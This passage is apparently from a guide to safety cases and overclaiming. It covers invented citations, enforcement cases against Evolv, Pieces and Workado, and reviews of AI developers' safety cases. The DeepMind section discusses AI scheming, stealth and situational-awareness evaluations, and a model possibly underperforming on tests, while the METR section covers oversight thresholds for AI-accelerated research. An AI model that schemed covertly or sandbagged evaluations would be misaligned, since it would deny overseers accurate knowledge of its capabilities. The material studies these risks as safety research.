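Some statements also became more certain as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Across the literature, 9 of the 37 citations for this point led to papers that did not address the order of events. Greenberg also found biased citation or similar distortions in 8 of 9 funded grant proposals.

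Greenberg studied why people believed the claim and did no experiments to test whether it was true. A study of one claim also can't show how common the pattern is, though this claim isn't the only example. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes similar mutual citation among surgeons who remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. Its map of the citations in 51 follow-up studies shows only two citations of an article that questioned whether the operation works.

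The four checks might not catch this kind of bias, because each supportive paper could pass all of them. The medication company should also record how it searched for trials and list the ones that found no benefit.

### Invented references

Some references cite studies that don't exist. In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. About 1 paper in 277 contained such a reference in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with 1 in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

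The audit compared each reference with the record for its stated identifier, then searched four databases for those that didn't match. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million. About 91% of the references it flagged were invented. Nobody estimated how many invented references it missed, and it excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology points out. Language models often invent references, and the rise in invented references coincided with the models' spread, but the audit couldn't establish the cause.

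The total is about 1 invented reference in 24,000. Even if the audit missed most of them, medical journals much more often cite real papers that don't support the sentence citing them. The letter may contain an example. CIDRAP quotes its statement that about one in four references contains errors. That matches the 2015 estimate, but the 2025 update had already lowered it to about one in six.

The share of bad references was far higher in some official documents. In August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) temporarily stopped the US health department from applying a new policy to grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The department's grant notices cited seven articles. Two appeared to be invented, and three more weren't in the journals named, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). Cooper called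 such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" in the opinion that accompanied the order, as quoted in The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*. The ruling isn't a final decision in the case.

South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after critics found that at least 6 of its 67 sources were fictitious. The responsible minister said the most likely explanation was that nobody had properly checked AI-generated citations, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes a similar problem in 2025 at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Outside researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of its reports were incorrect, and the agency later corrected some of the links.

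Software can now look up every reference in a document, and the medication company should use it before anyone reviews the case. But a successful lookup shows only that the source exists. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that citations that don't support the statements they're attached to can distort medical recommendations, just as invented ones can.

### When a company's own figure returns as an outside source

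Suppose the medication company surveys its users and announces that the assistant cuts wrong doses by 30%. A newspaper prints the figure, and a consultancy's market report cites the newspaper. A year later, the company cites the market report as outside evidence in its assurance case. The reference is real and the figure matches, but the only data behind the figure came from the company's own survey.

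This circular support can greatly inflate confidence. If the survey has a likelihood ratio of 3, it should raise a belief from 50% to 75%. Someone who mistakes the survey, the newspaper and the market report for three independent findings would use a ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and raise the same belief to 96%.

Errors can spread in the same way. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, concluded that only 5 of the 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI agents accurately pointed to real sources. According to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI*, GPTZero warned that news reports and AI models could repeat the report's errors. A reader might then find the same unsupported statement in several apparently separate sources.

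Assurance 2.0 forbids circular links within an argument, and software can check a case's diagram for them. The software wouldn't find the loop through the newspaper, because the diagram would show the market report as a separate item of evidence.

A reviewer has to trace the figure back to whoever collected the data, then count the sets of data instead of the documents. If the source is the company's survey, the case should cite the survey and label it as the company's own. Sometimes the citations don't lead to any data. Researchers who traced claims about how many physicians die by suicide could not identify a single primary source, according to *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”*. Every chain of citations ended in a claim without a reference, a paper that didn't appear to contain the claim, or a document they couldn't open.

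## Writing public statements that match the evidence

A misleading figure is easiest to correct before anyone repeats it. Newspapers, consultants and hospitals will take most of what they know about the medication assistant from the company's website, and few will ask to see the test record.

An overclaim is a statement stronger than its evidence supports. It can go too far in four ways.

| Way | What the company has | What it writes |
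|---|---|---|
| Kind | A test of the safeguard | "The assistant prevents injuries" |
| Scope | A result for safeguard 2.3 in the web app | "Our products recognise dangerous doses" |
| Strength | 4 misses in 2,000 prompts | "Only 2 questions in 1,000 will ever get through" |
| Independence | A test that its own engineers wrote and scored | "Validated" or "certified" |

Correcting one of these errors doesn't correct the others. If a laboratory repeated the test, that would justify "independently tested" but not "prevents injuries". Even a short phrase can contain all four errors. "Certified 99.8% safe" implies an outside certifier, presents a test score as a safety record, omits the version and gives a single figure with no range.

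### A procedure for drafting

The company can draft each statement in five steps:

1. Name the tester, the version, the date, the number of cases and the conditions.
2. Name the kind of evidence in ordinary words, such as "in a test" or "among people who used it".
3. Say what nobody has tested.
4. Say when the statement expires.
5. Have someone outside marketing trace every sentence to its record.

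Naming the tester takes care, because "independent" can describe anyone from a colleague to a foreign laboratory. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, uses four levels. I0 is the team that built or runs the system, I1 is a separate team under the same managers, I2 is a function inside the organisation with its own reporting line, and I3 is an outside party that does not depend commercially on the outcome. The medication company's test is I0. A laboratory that hopes for more work from the company might not qualify as I3.

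No statement can list everything that nobody has tested, so the company should mention the untested cases that readers would otherwise assume it had tested, such as skin patches and conversations in which the dose emerges over several messages.

An expiry condition matters because old web pages and brochures stay in circulation. In Srivastava's method, each item of evidence has a review date, the exact configuration tested and the changes that would invalidate it. A public statement needs only a short version, with a date and version number, so that someone who finds the page in 2028 can see that it is old.

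The person tracing the sentences should open each record without the author's help. The company should narrow or delete any sentence that no record supports. Any important limit belongs in the sentence people are most likely to quote, as the confusion over Meta's Llama 4 score shows.

### Four sentences rewritten

Suppose the company is preparing its website for the launch on 1 March 2027, and the draft begins with "Certified 99.8% safe." A supportable version would be:

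> In our own test on 12 February 2027, safeguard 2.3 sent 1,996 of 2,000 test questions about dangerous doses to a pharmacist and missed 4.

The revised statement drops "certified" because no outside body has certified the assistant, and it uses "our own" to make clear who ran the test. It drops "safe" because the engineers counted forwarded questions, not injuries. It gives a count instead of a percentage because people could mistake 99.8% for the share of users who come to no harm, and it specifies "test questions" for the same reason. The version and date let readers check whether the test covered the software they are using.

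The draft continues, "The assistant protects patients from overdoses." The company could write instead:

> We built the assistant to send questions about dangerous doses to a pharmacist. We do not yet know whether it prevents injuries. By December 2027 we will publish a comparison with people on our waiting list.

"Protects" is a claim about outcomes, so the new version describes the assistant's purpose, which the company can support with its design documents. On its own, "we built the assistant to" would still mislead people who mistake a purpose for a result, so the next sentence states what is unknown. The new version drops "patients" because the assistant also serves people who aren't under a doctor's care. It replaces "overdoses" with "questions about dangerous doses" because the assistant handles questions and cannot see what anyone takes. The promised date makes it harder for the company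 to drop the study quietly if the results are disappointing.

Another line reads, "Our safeguard checks every question, on every device." A check on launch day supports only this:

> On 1 March 2027 we confirmed that safeguard 2.3 was running in the web app. The older phone app does not have it, so please use the web app to ask about doses.

To support "every question", the company would need a log that matched a separate count of incoming questions. It has checked only one day, so the sentence gives the day. "Every device" was false, and the new version tells users of the older app what to do. The company should also close the gap, and then it can delete the warning.

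The draft ends, "We guarantee that 998 in every 1,000 dangerous questions reach a pharmacist." The replacement is longer:

> The safeguard missed 2 in every 1,000 test questions. Allowing for chance, it could miss as many as 23 in every 1,000 questions like these, and we do not know how often it misses other kinds. Anyone who may have taken too much should call a pharmacist or the emergency services, whatever the assistant tells them. These figures apply until 31 August 2027, or until we change the model, the safeguard or its settings.

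The statement no longer includes a guarantee because no sample can support one. The figure of 23 is the upper end of the interval around the test result, assuming that paraphrases of the same question tend to succeed or fail together. "Questions like these" limits the estimate to the kind of prompt the company tried. The advice to call someone gives a worried reader a way to act on the uncertainty, and the last sentence specifies when the statement stops applying.

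A poster has no room for all this detail, but a short statement can be accurate if it makes a modest claim. For example, "Our safeguard looks for dangerous doses and alerts a pharmacist when it finds one" doesn't need a success rate because it only describes what the safeguard does.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells AI-based scanners as an alternative to metal detectors at the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. In 2021 its chief executive said the company had the signatures of "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to the BBC.

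In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC's examples included a seven-inch knife that a scanner reportedly missed at a school in October 2022 and that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, which led to a 50% false alarm rate.

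The best-known test of the scanner shows that "all weapons" was an overclaim of strength. A sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested it at a stadium in Ohio in 2021. Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did fairly well, but withheld a 52-page one, according to NBC Chicago. The longer report, which became public by mistake, shows that the scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* mentions 24 walk-throughs with large knives. If the 58% comes from those, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 78%. Using a stadium test to sell scanners to schools also raises a question of scope, because pupils carry laptops and ring binders, which the FTC alleged the scanners flagged.

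Evolv misdescribed the independent testing of its scanner in Britain. A February 2024 press release listed the UK government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) among testers who had found the scanner "highly effective at detecting firearms". The BBC found that the NPSA doesn't do this kind of testing. Silicon UK reports that Evolv then changed the wording to say that an independent British company had "tested and validated" the scanner using NPSA standards. The company, Metrix NDT, confirmed it had run tests but said it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because judging the results was outside its remit.

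The NPSA, a government body, publishes a *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method*, but publishing a method does not mean that it has tested anyone's product. Evolv could have written that Metrix NDT tested the scanner to NPSA standards, and then given the results.

Evolv settled the FTC's case without admitting or denying the allegations. On 5 December 2024, a judge signed the agreed order that accompanies the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). It bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must produce that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The order also covers claims implied by a product name or picture. Some schools gained the right to cancel their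 contracts.

In its reply, Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations, said the inquiry concerned past marketing language, and stressed that the FTC had not challenged the product's fundamental effectiveness. It also pointed to two recent cases in which schools had found guns with its scanners. Those cases show that the scanner can find a gun, but they don't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many guns it missed. The lack of an FTC challenge also provides no test data on the product's effectiveness.

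### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading content that the AI produces.

The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and that the advertising may have broken the state's consumer protection law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The two sides announced no trial or finding of fault. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have a third party substantiate them. The settlement included no civil penalties, the National Law Review notes.

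Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement did not resolve whether the rate was accurate.

The dispute was about whether the evidence was strong enough to support the claim. Showing with 95% confidence that the severe hallucination rate is below 1 in 100,000 would require checking about 300,000 independent summaries and finding no severe hallucinations. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but only those that someone has checked count towards the 300,000.

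Readers also need to know what the rate counts and whether it is per summary or per sentence. One severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 in 5.4 million summaries. If the rate were per sentence, and each summary had 50 sentences, there would be about 2,700. The definition of "severe" could change the total just as much. Requiring Pieces to disclose its definitions was therefore a sensible remedy, even without agreement on the figure.

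### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, training it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. On other kinds of text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written examples. Workado overclaimed the scope of the evidence by applying a result for research abstracts to its customers' marketing copy.

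The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it had to email customers about the settlement. Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*. In the letter to customers, which the FTC drafted, Workado writes that "The FTC says we didn't have proof" for the 98% claim.

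The FTC had a strong case against the 98.3% claim, but its own publicity also went further than its evidence. Its announcement quoted an official saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss" and gave the product's accuracy on general text as 53%. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If that figure and the 74.5% accuracy came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model also classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

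### What the rules require

American advertising law requires a company to have its evidence before it makes a claim, a rule called prior substantiation. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) applies this rule when it objects that nobody had substantiated the accuracy figure "at the time the representation was made". If the medication company advertised its miss rate on 11 February, a good test result on 12 February would come too late. The order also requires Workado to have sufficiently recent evidence each time it repeats a claim. It doesn't bind other companies, but an expiry date is a simple way to meet the same standard.

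California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower rule for developers of the largest AI models, who may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had traced its statement to a dated record could much more easily show that it was reasonable. The rule would not cover the medication company, though it might cover the supplier of its model.

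ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone, and it asks companies not to call themselves "ISO certified". They should name the standard and edition, as in "certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023". ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires bodies that certify management systems to stop clients from implying that such a certificate covers a product. The medication company could write that its AI management system is certified and name the certifier, but it could not put "ISO 42001 certified" beside the assistant's name.

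### Papers that label their own evidence

Some researchers now state the limits of their evidence before giving results. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) combines 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework into 12 controls for AI in road transport, and separates three levels of evidence.

| Level | Procedure | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| L1, internal verification | Software follows every link between obligations, controls and records | That experts would agree with the links |
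| L2, scenario demonstration | The same software analyses four invented road systems | That a real operator would satisfy an auditor |
| L3, external validation | Experts assess the links, or practitioners use the framework in the field | Nothing yet, because nobody has done it |

On average, the controls address 91.7% of the obligations in three of the four invented systems. Butt and colleagues call this "scoped framework coverage" and warn against reading it as compliance. But they call the software a "validation tool" in the paper's full title, and they use "structural validation" for L1 and L2 together. People who see only the title could easily assume the work reached L3.

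Srivastava makes a similar separation in *R-BED*. The software tests check that the code follows the written method, and a script recalculates the numbers in an invented example about an AI agent that issues refunds. Neither shows that the method leads to better decisions, and Srivastava lists seven untested hypotheses.

The refund example also shows how to label the strength of a result. The company wants to show that its controls let through no more than 10% of forbidden refunds. After 25 attempts with no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 13.7%, so Srivastava labels the claim "unresolved". After 60 attempts with no failure, the limit falls to 6.0% and the label becomes "supported (bounded)", which limits the claim to the version and conditions tested. A public statement that reported only a perfect score would not show this difference.

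*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) reports that the agent software Praxa passed all 1,027 of its unit tests, which check small pieces of code. The paper's summary states that Creadore ran these tests and that nobody has reproduced them independently. It also states that adding a reliability feature made no difference in a pilot, with 17 successes in 36 attempts both with and without it, and that the evidence does not establish any benefit to users.

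In all three papers, people assess their own work. Labels help readers see which evidence to ask for next, but they don't make that work more reliable.

### Does careful wording put honest companies at a disadvantage?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between the medication company and a rival whose product is equally good and got the same test result. The medication company writes that its safeguard missed 4 of 2,000 test questions and could miss as many as 23 in 1,000. The rival writes "clinically validated, 99.8% accurate". If the hospital compares only these headline claims, it will choose the rival.

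Penalties don't yet remove this advantage. Evolv paid no monetary relief and Pieces no civil penalty. Evolv estimated that customers' right to cancel affected about 4% of its annual recurring revenue, and the order came more than two years after the earliest contracts it covered. According to Silicon UK, the New York school where the stabbing took place also replaced its Evolv scanners with metal detectors and is suing the company. A company that cared only about money might still decide that overclaiming pays.

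The objection is therefore largely right about markets where buyers can't check what they read, but it is a better argument for enforcing the rules against everyone than for letting honest companies exaggerate too. The FTC official who made the coin-toss remark also said that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers.

Certification could help buyers tell the companies apart. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, suggests that a voluntary scheme could encourage companies to compete on trustworthiness if it is rigorous and independent. It also reports concern that requiring certification before release would favour established firms, which can more easily afford it.

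A cheaper option is for the hospital to send every bidder the same form, asking who tested the product, which version they tested, when, on how many cases and under what conditions, as well as what nobody tested and when the result expires. The medication company already publishes these details on its website and can copy them. The rival has to supply the same details or leave the boxes empty, because "clinically validated" doesn't answer any of the questions.

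## Reviewing a finished case for overclaims

Suppose the medication company fills in the hospital's form and attaches its whole assurance case. A reviewer at the hospital now has to work out how much of it to believe. Six steps, taken in this order, should expose most overclaims:

1. Fix the decision that the case serves.
2. Label each item of evidence by kind and source.
3. Reduce each claim to what its evidence supports.
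4. List the defeaters.
5. Build the best opposing case.
6. Record the doubts that remain.

The decision comes first because it determines how much evidence is enough. This hospital has to decide whether to recommend the assistant, from April 2027, to every adult who goes home with new medicines. The same evidence might justify a smaller step, such as letting 50 volunteers try the web app while a nurse phones each of them weekly.

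To label the evidence, the reviewer lists the attachments and notes which claim each one supports, which of the four kinds it is for that claim, and who produced it. This is tedious but finds gaps quickly. For example, if 11 of 14 attachments are the company's own test records and none of the 14 contains injury counts, the reviewer can see that any claim about injury rates is poorly supported.

To decide how far a claim should be reduced, it helps to set it aside, read only the evidence and write the strongest claim that the evidence supports. If the company's claim goes further, it overclaims in kind, scope, strength or independence. A reviewer who reads the company's claim first is more likely to interpret the evidence as supporting it.

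A defeater should be specific enough for someone to settle. "The test may be unrepresentative" is too vague to investigate, but an engineer can check in an afternoon whether "a filter that reacts only to large numbers would pass this test".

The opposing case combines the defeaters into the strongest argument for refusing. In this example, the argument might be that a crude filter could have achieved the same test score, that one of the company's apps has no safeguard, and that nobody has counted injuries. The reviewer only has to show that the company hasn't justified its conclusion, not that the assistant will hurt anyone. The reviewer should write the opposing case before reading the company's list of limitations, because that list might narrow the search.

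For each remaining doubt, the record should name who could settle it and who accepts the risk in the meantime. If an outside adviser has signed the case, the record should also list what the adviser read and which doubts were still open when they signed, because a signature alone doesn't show either.

### The verdict on the four claims

| Company's claim | Best evidence | Main defeater | Verdict |
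|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard passed the test | The company's own test, with 4 misses in 2,000 prompts | The company may have chosen the pass mark afterwards | Accept, with the version, date and tester, if a dated plan gives the pass mark |
| The safeguard recognises dangerous doses | The same test, and a pharmacist's comments on the prompts | A crude filter might do as well, and no prompt mentions skin patches | Not yet supported |
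| The safeguard is active for all users | A check of the web app on 1 March 2027 | The older phone app has no safeguard | False, but accept "running in the web app on 1 March 2027" |
| Users are not harmed | None | Nobody has compared injuries with a baseline | Unsupported, so delete it |

The three failed claims need different repairs. For the second, the company needs enough new templates, including harmless doses and patches, to rule out a miss rate above its own 1% limit. For the third, an engineer needs to protect the older app, and the fourth needs months of follow-up.

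The hospital shouldn't recommend the assistant to every patient on this evidence. It could reasonably run the small trial with volunteers, which would also start to provide the missing injury data.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Gemini had done badly in tests of these abilities, so they concluded that it lacked at least one of them.

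*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside team examined this argument. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

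Each member first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle on one view too early. The team then checked the logic, read the cited sources, assessed the test results and built opposing cases. They followed Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped create, so their satisfaction with the method isn't independent evidence that it works.

The reviewers had trouble with the first step, identifying the decision that the safety case was meant to support. DeepMind's summary document for Gemini cites the case, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had relied on it to release the model or had written it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision. DeepMind also hadn't defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands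 of casualties.

The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. The paper's summary calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, but the diagram of the argument drops "almost certainly" and the restriction to scheming, stating that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind. But a claim that relies on oversight needs evidence about oversight, which tests of the model can't provide.

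#### How the reviewers weighed the tests

The reviewers rated in words how strongly the tests supported each claim. They did not use numerical confirmation measures because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate |
| Gemini does worse than humans on those tests | Moderate |
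| Gemini lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| Gemini fails the tests of situational awareness | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

Even the narrow claims about test performance had only moderate support. DeepMind had compared the model with very few people, and its researchers called their pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They also acknowledged that the model might have underperformed, in which case the results would understate what it can do.

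The broader claims had weaker support because the tests mostly examined the model by itself in a single session. In real use it may have tools, stored memory and information from earlier sessions. A model might also fail a test of awareness because it plans badly or stops too soon.

The number of tests overstated the evidence. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one task, so Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The medication company's paraphrases have the same problem.

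#### What the cited sources supported

DeepMind's researchers described it as "expert consensus" that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, and cited two works. The reviewers found that one supported the idea that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but didn't specify how much awareness. The other also discussed failures that need none, which DeepMind's paper left out. DeepMind had cited three more papers on the level of awareness required, but these mainly measured awareness or related abilities and set no danger threshold. Together, the sources supported the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

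Another premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They found a short paragraph arguing that companies' oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs.

The reviewers challenged this premise by citing two accidents in which ordinary controls had failed. A faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone in 2024. Only the CrowdStrike accident meets the reviewers' definition, because Knight Capital's loss is below their $1 billion threshold. Neither accident involved anyone acting covertly, so they are better objections to DeepMind's broad claim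 about severe harm than to its narrower claim about scheming.

#### Defeaters, opposing cases and credit

Two reviewers each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters and then criticised the other's work. Their final list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind's researchers had already noted. DeepMind's researchers deserve credit for that, but they neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why those risks were acceptable.

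The team also built three opposing cases. The first was that behavioural tests alone can't show that a dangerous ability is absent. The second was that DeepMind hadn't shown that human oversight works as well as the argument assumes. The third was that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as how it controls changes and whether commercial pressure could weaken its safeguards.

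Barrett and colleagues praised the clear structure of the argument, the thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them. They called the case unusually explicit for a public safety justification of advanced AI, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone. If DeepMind had published only its conclusion, outsiders couldn't have done this review, and the company would have received less criticism. The reviewers worried that their paper might discourage other developers from publishing.

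One weakness of the review is that it applied the standard for a release decision to a document that may have been a research paper, where a missing list of hazards matters much less. But the findings about the tests and the cited sources hold whatever DeepMind's purpose was.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Barrett's team saw little non-public information, so readers can check nearly all of its reasoning. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has seen far more at Anthropic, but readers can check less of what it found.

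Reviewers' access to Anthropic's material varied during 2026. Anthropic shared the unredacted report and other materials with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March. METR thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions after its comments.

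The most extensive review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

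The speed matters because Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The company plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development by then. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the company below that threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

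METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" may have been true, but it was an overclaim of strength because it left out the uncertainty in the estimate of 1.97. If that estimate is even slightly too low, the company has already crossed the threshold. The wording "about 2, and possibly more" would have included that uncertainty.

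In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. It disagreed about the warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed.

METR itself estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It limited this claim to well-specified tasks and warned that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the real improvement. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because staff had put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In a review of an earlier report in May, METR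 (2026) had already noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason to withhold the evidence, but without it readers have to treat the estimate as the judgement of a well-informed outsider. METR takes no payment for its reviews, though KSL reports that AI companies give it free access to their models.

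METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions depend on redacted evidence. The medication company could do the same if its supplier refused to let it publish details of the model.

### The Nimrod Review

The best-known warning about safety cases comes from the 2009 Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Haddon-Cave observed that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants, and he warned their writers against "the trap of assuming the conclusion" and then looking for support instead of properly analysing the risks.

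The medication company would make this mistake if it collected thousands of log entries showing questions that reached a pharmacist but never looked for questions missing from the log.

SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, traces part of the problem to the usual definitions of a safety case. Most require a convincing argument that the system is safe, so writers look for one. The UK's nuclear regulator instead defines a safety case as a description of the risks and of the reasonable measures for controlling them. The guidance goes further and proposes that a case include arguments for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system.

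The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has proposed that certification focus on trying to show that a system is unsafe. SCSC objects that this could replace one bias with another. That objection is fair if the same person builds the opposing case and makes the decision, but it is weaker if the hospital compares the company's argument with the reviewer's.

The guidance also recommends asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", because mostly people who agree respond to the latter. Under the guidance, a case is also successful if it shows clearly that nobody can yet support the main claim. By that standard, the medication company's case could be useful to the hospital even though three of its four claims fail.

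### Whether safety cases work

Even a careful review of a safety case can't show whether writing safety cases makes systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work in the field, found very little research on this question in *Safety Cases* (2021). The main study they cite is a 2017 NASA report, which was based on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners, according to SCSC. Its evidence was therefore largely the opinions of people who write about safety cases or use them. Habli and colleagues describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

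They conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, but they don't conclude that safety cases fail. Companies rarely publish their cases or share data, and researchers have few comparison groups and little funding. Most other safety activities lack good evidence too. There is plausible interpretive evidence that safety cases are valuable, but almost no outcome evidence.

Habli and colleagues argue that a study should compare safety cases with another use of the same money, such as following detailed industry rules. They also want researchers to test whether safety cases help in the way they are supposed to. For example, an experiment could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence, with a fault hidden in it, and show only one group an explicit argument. If 40% of reviewers found the fault without the argument and 70% with it, the experiment would need about 42 people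 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would show whether the argument helps reviewers find faults, but not whether it prevents accidents.

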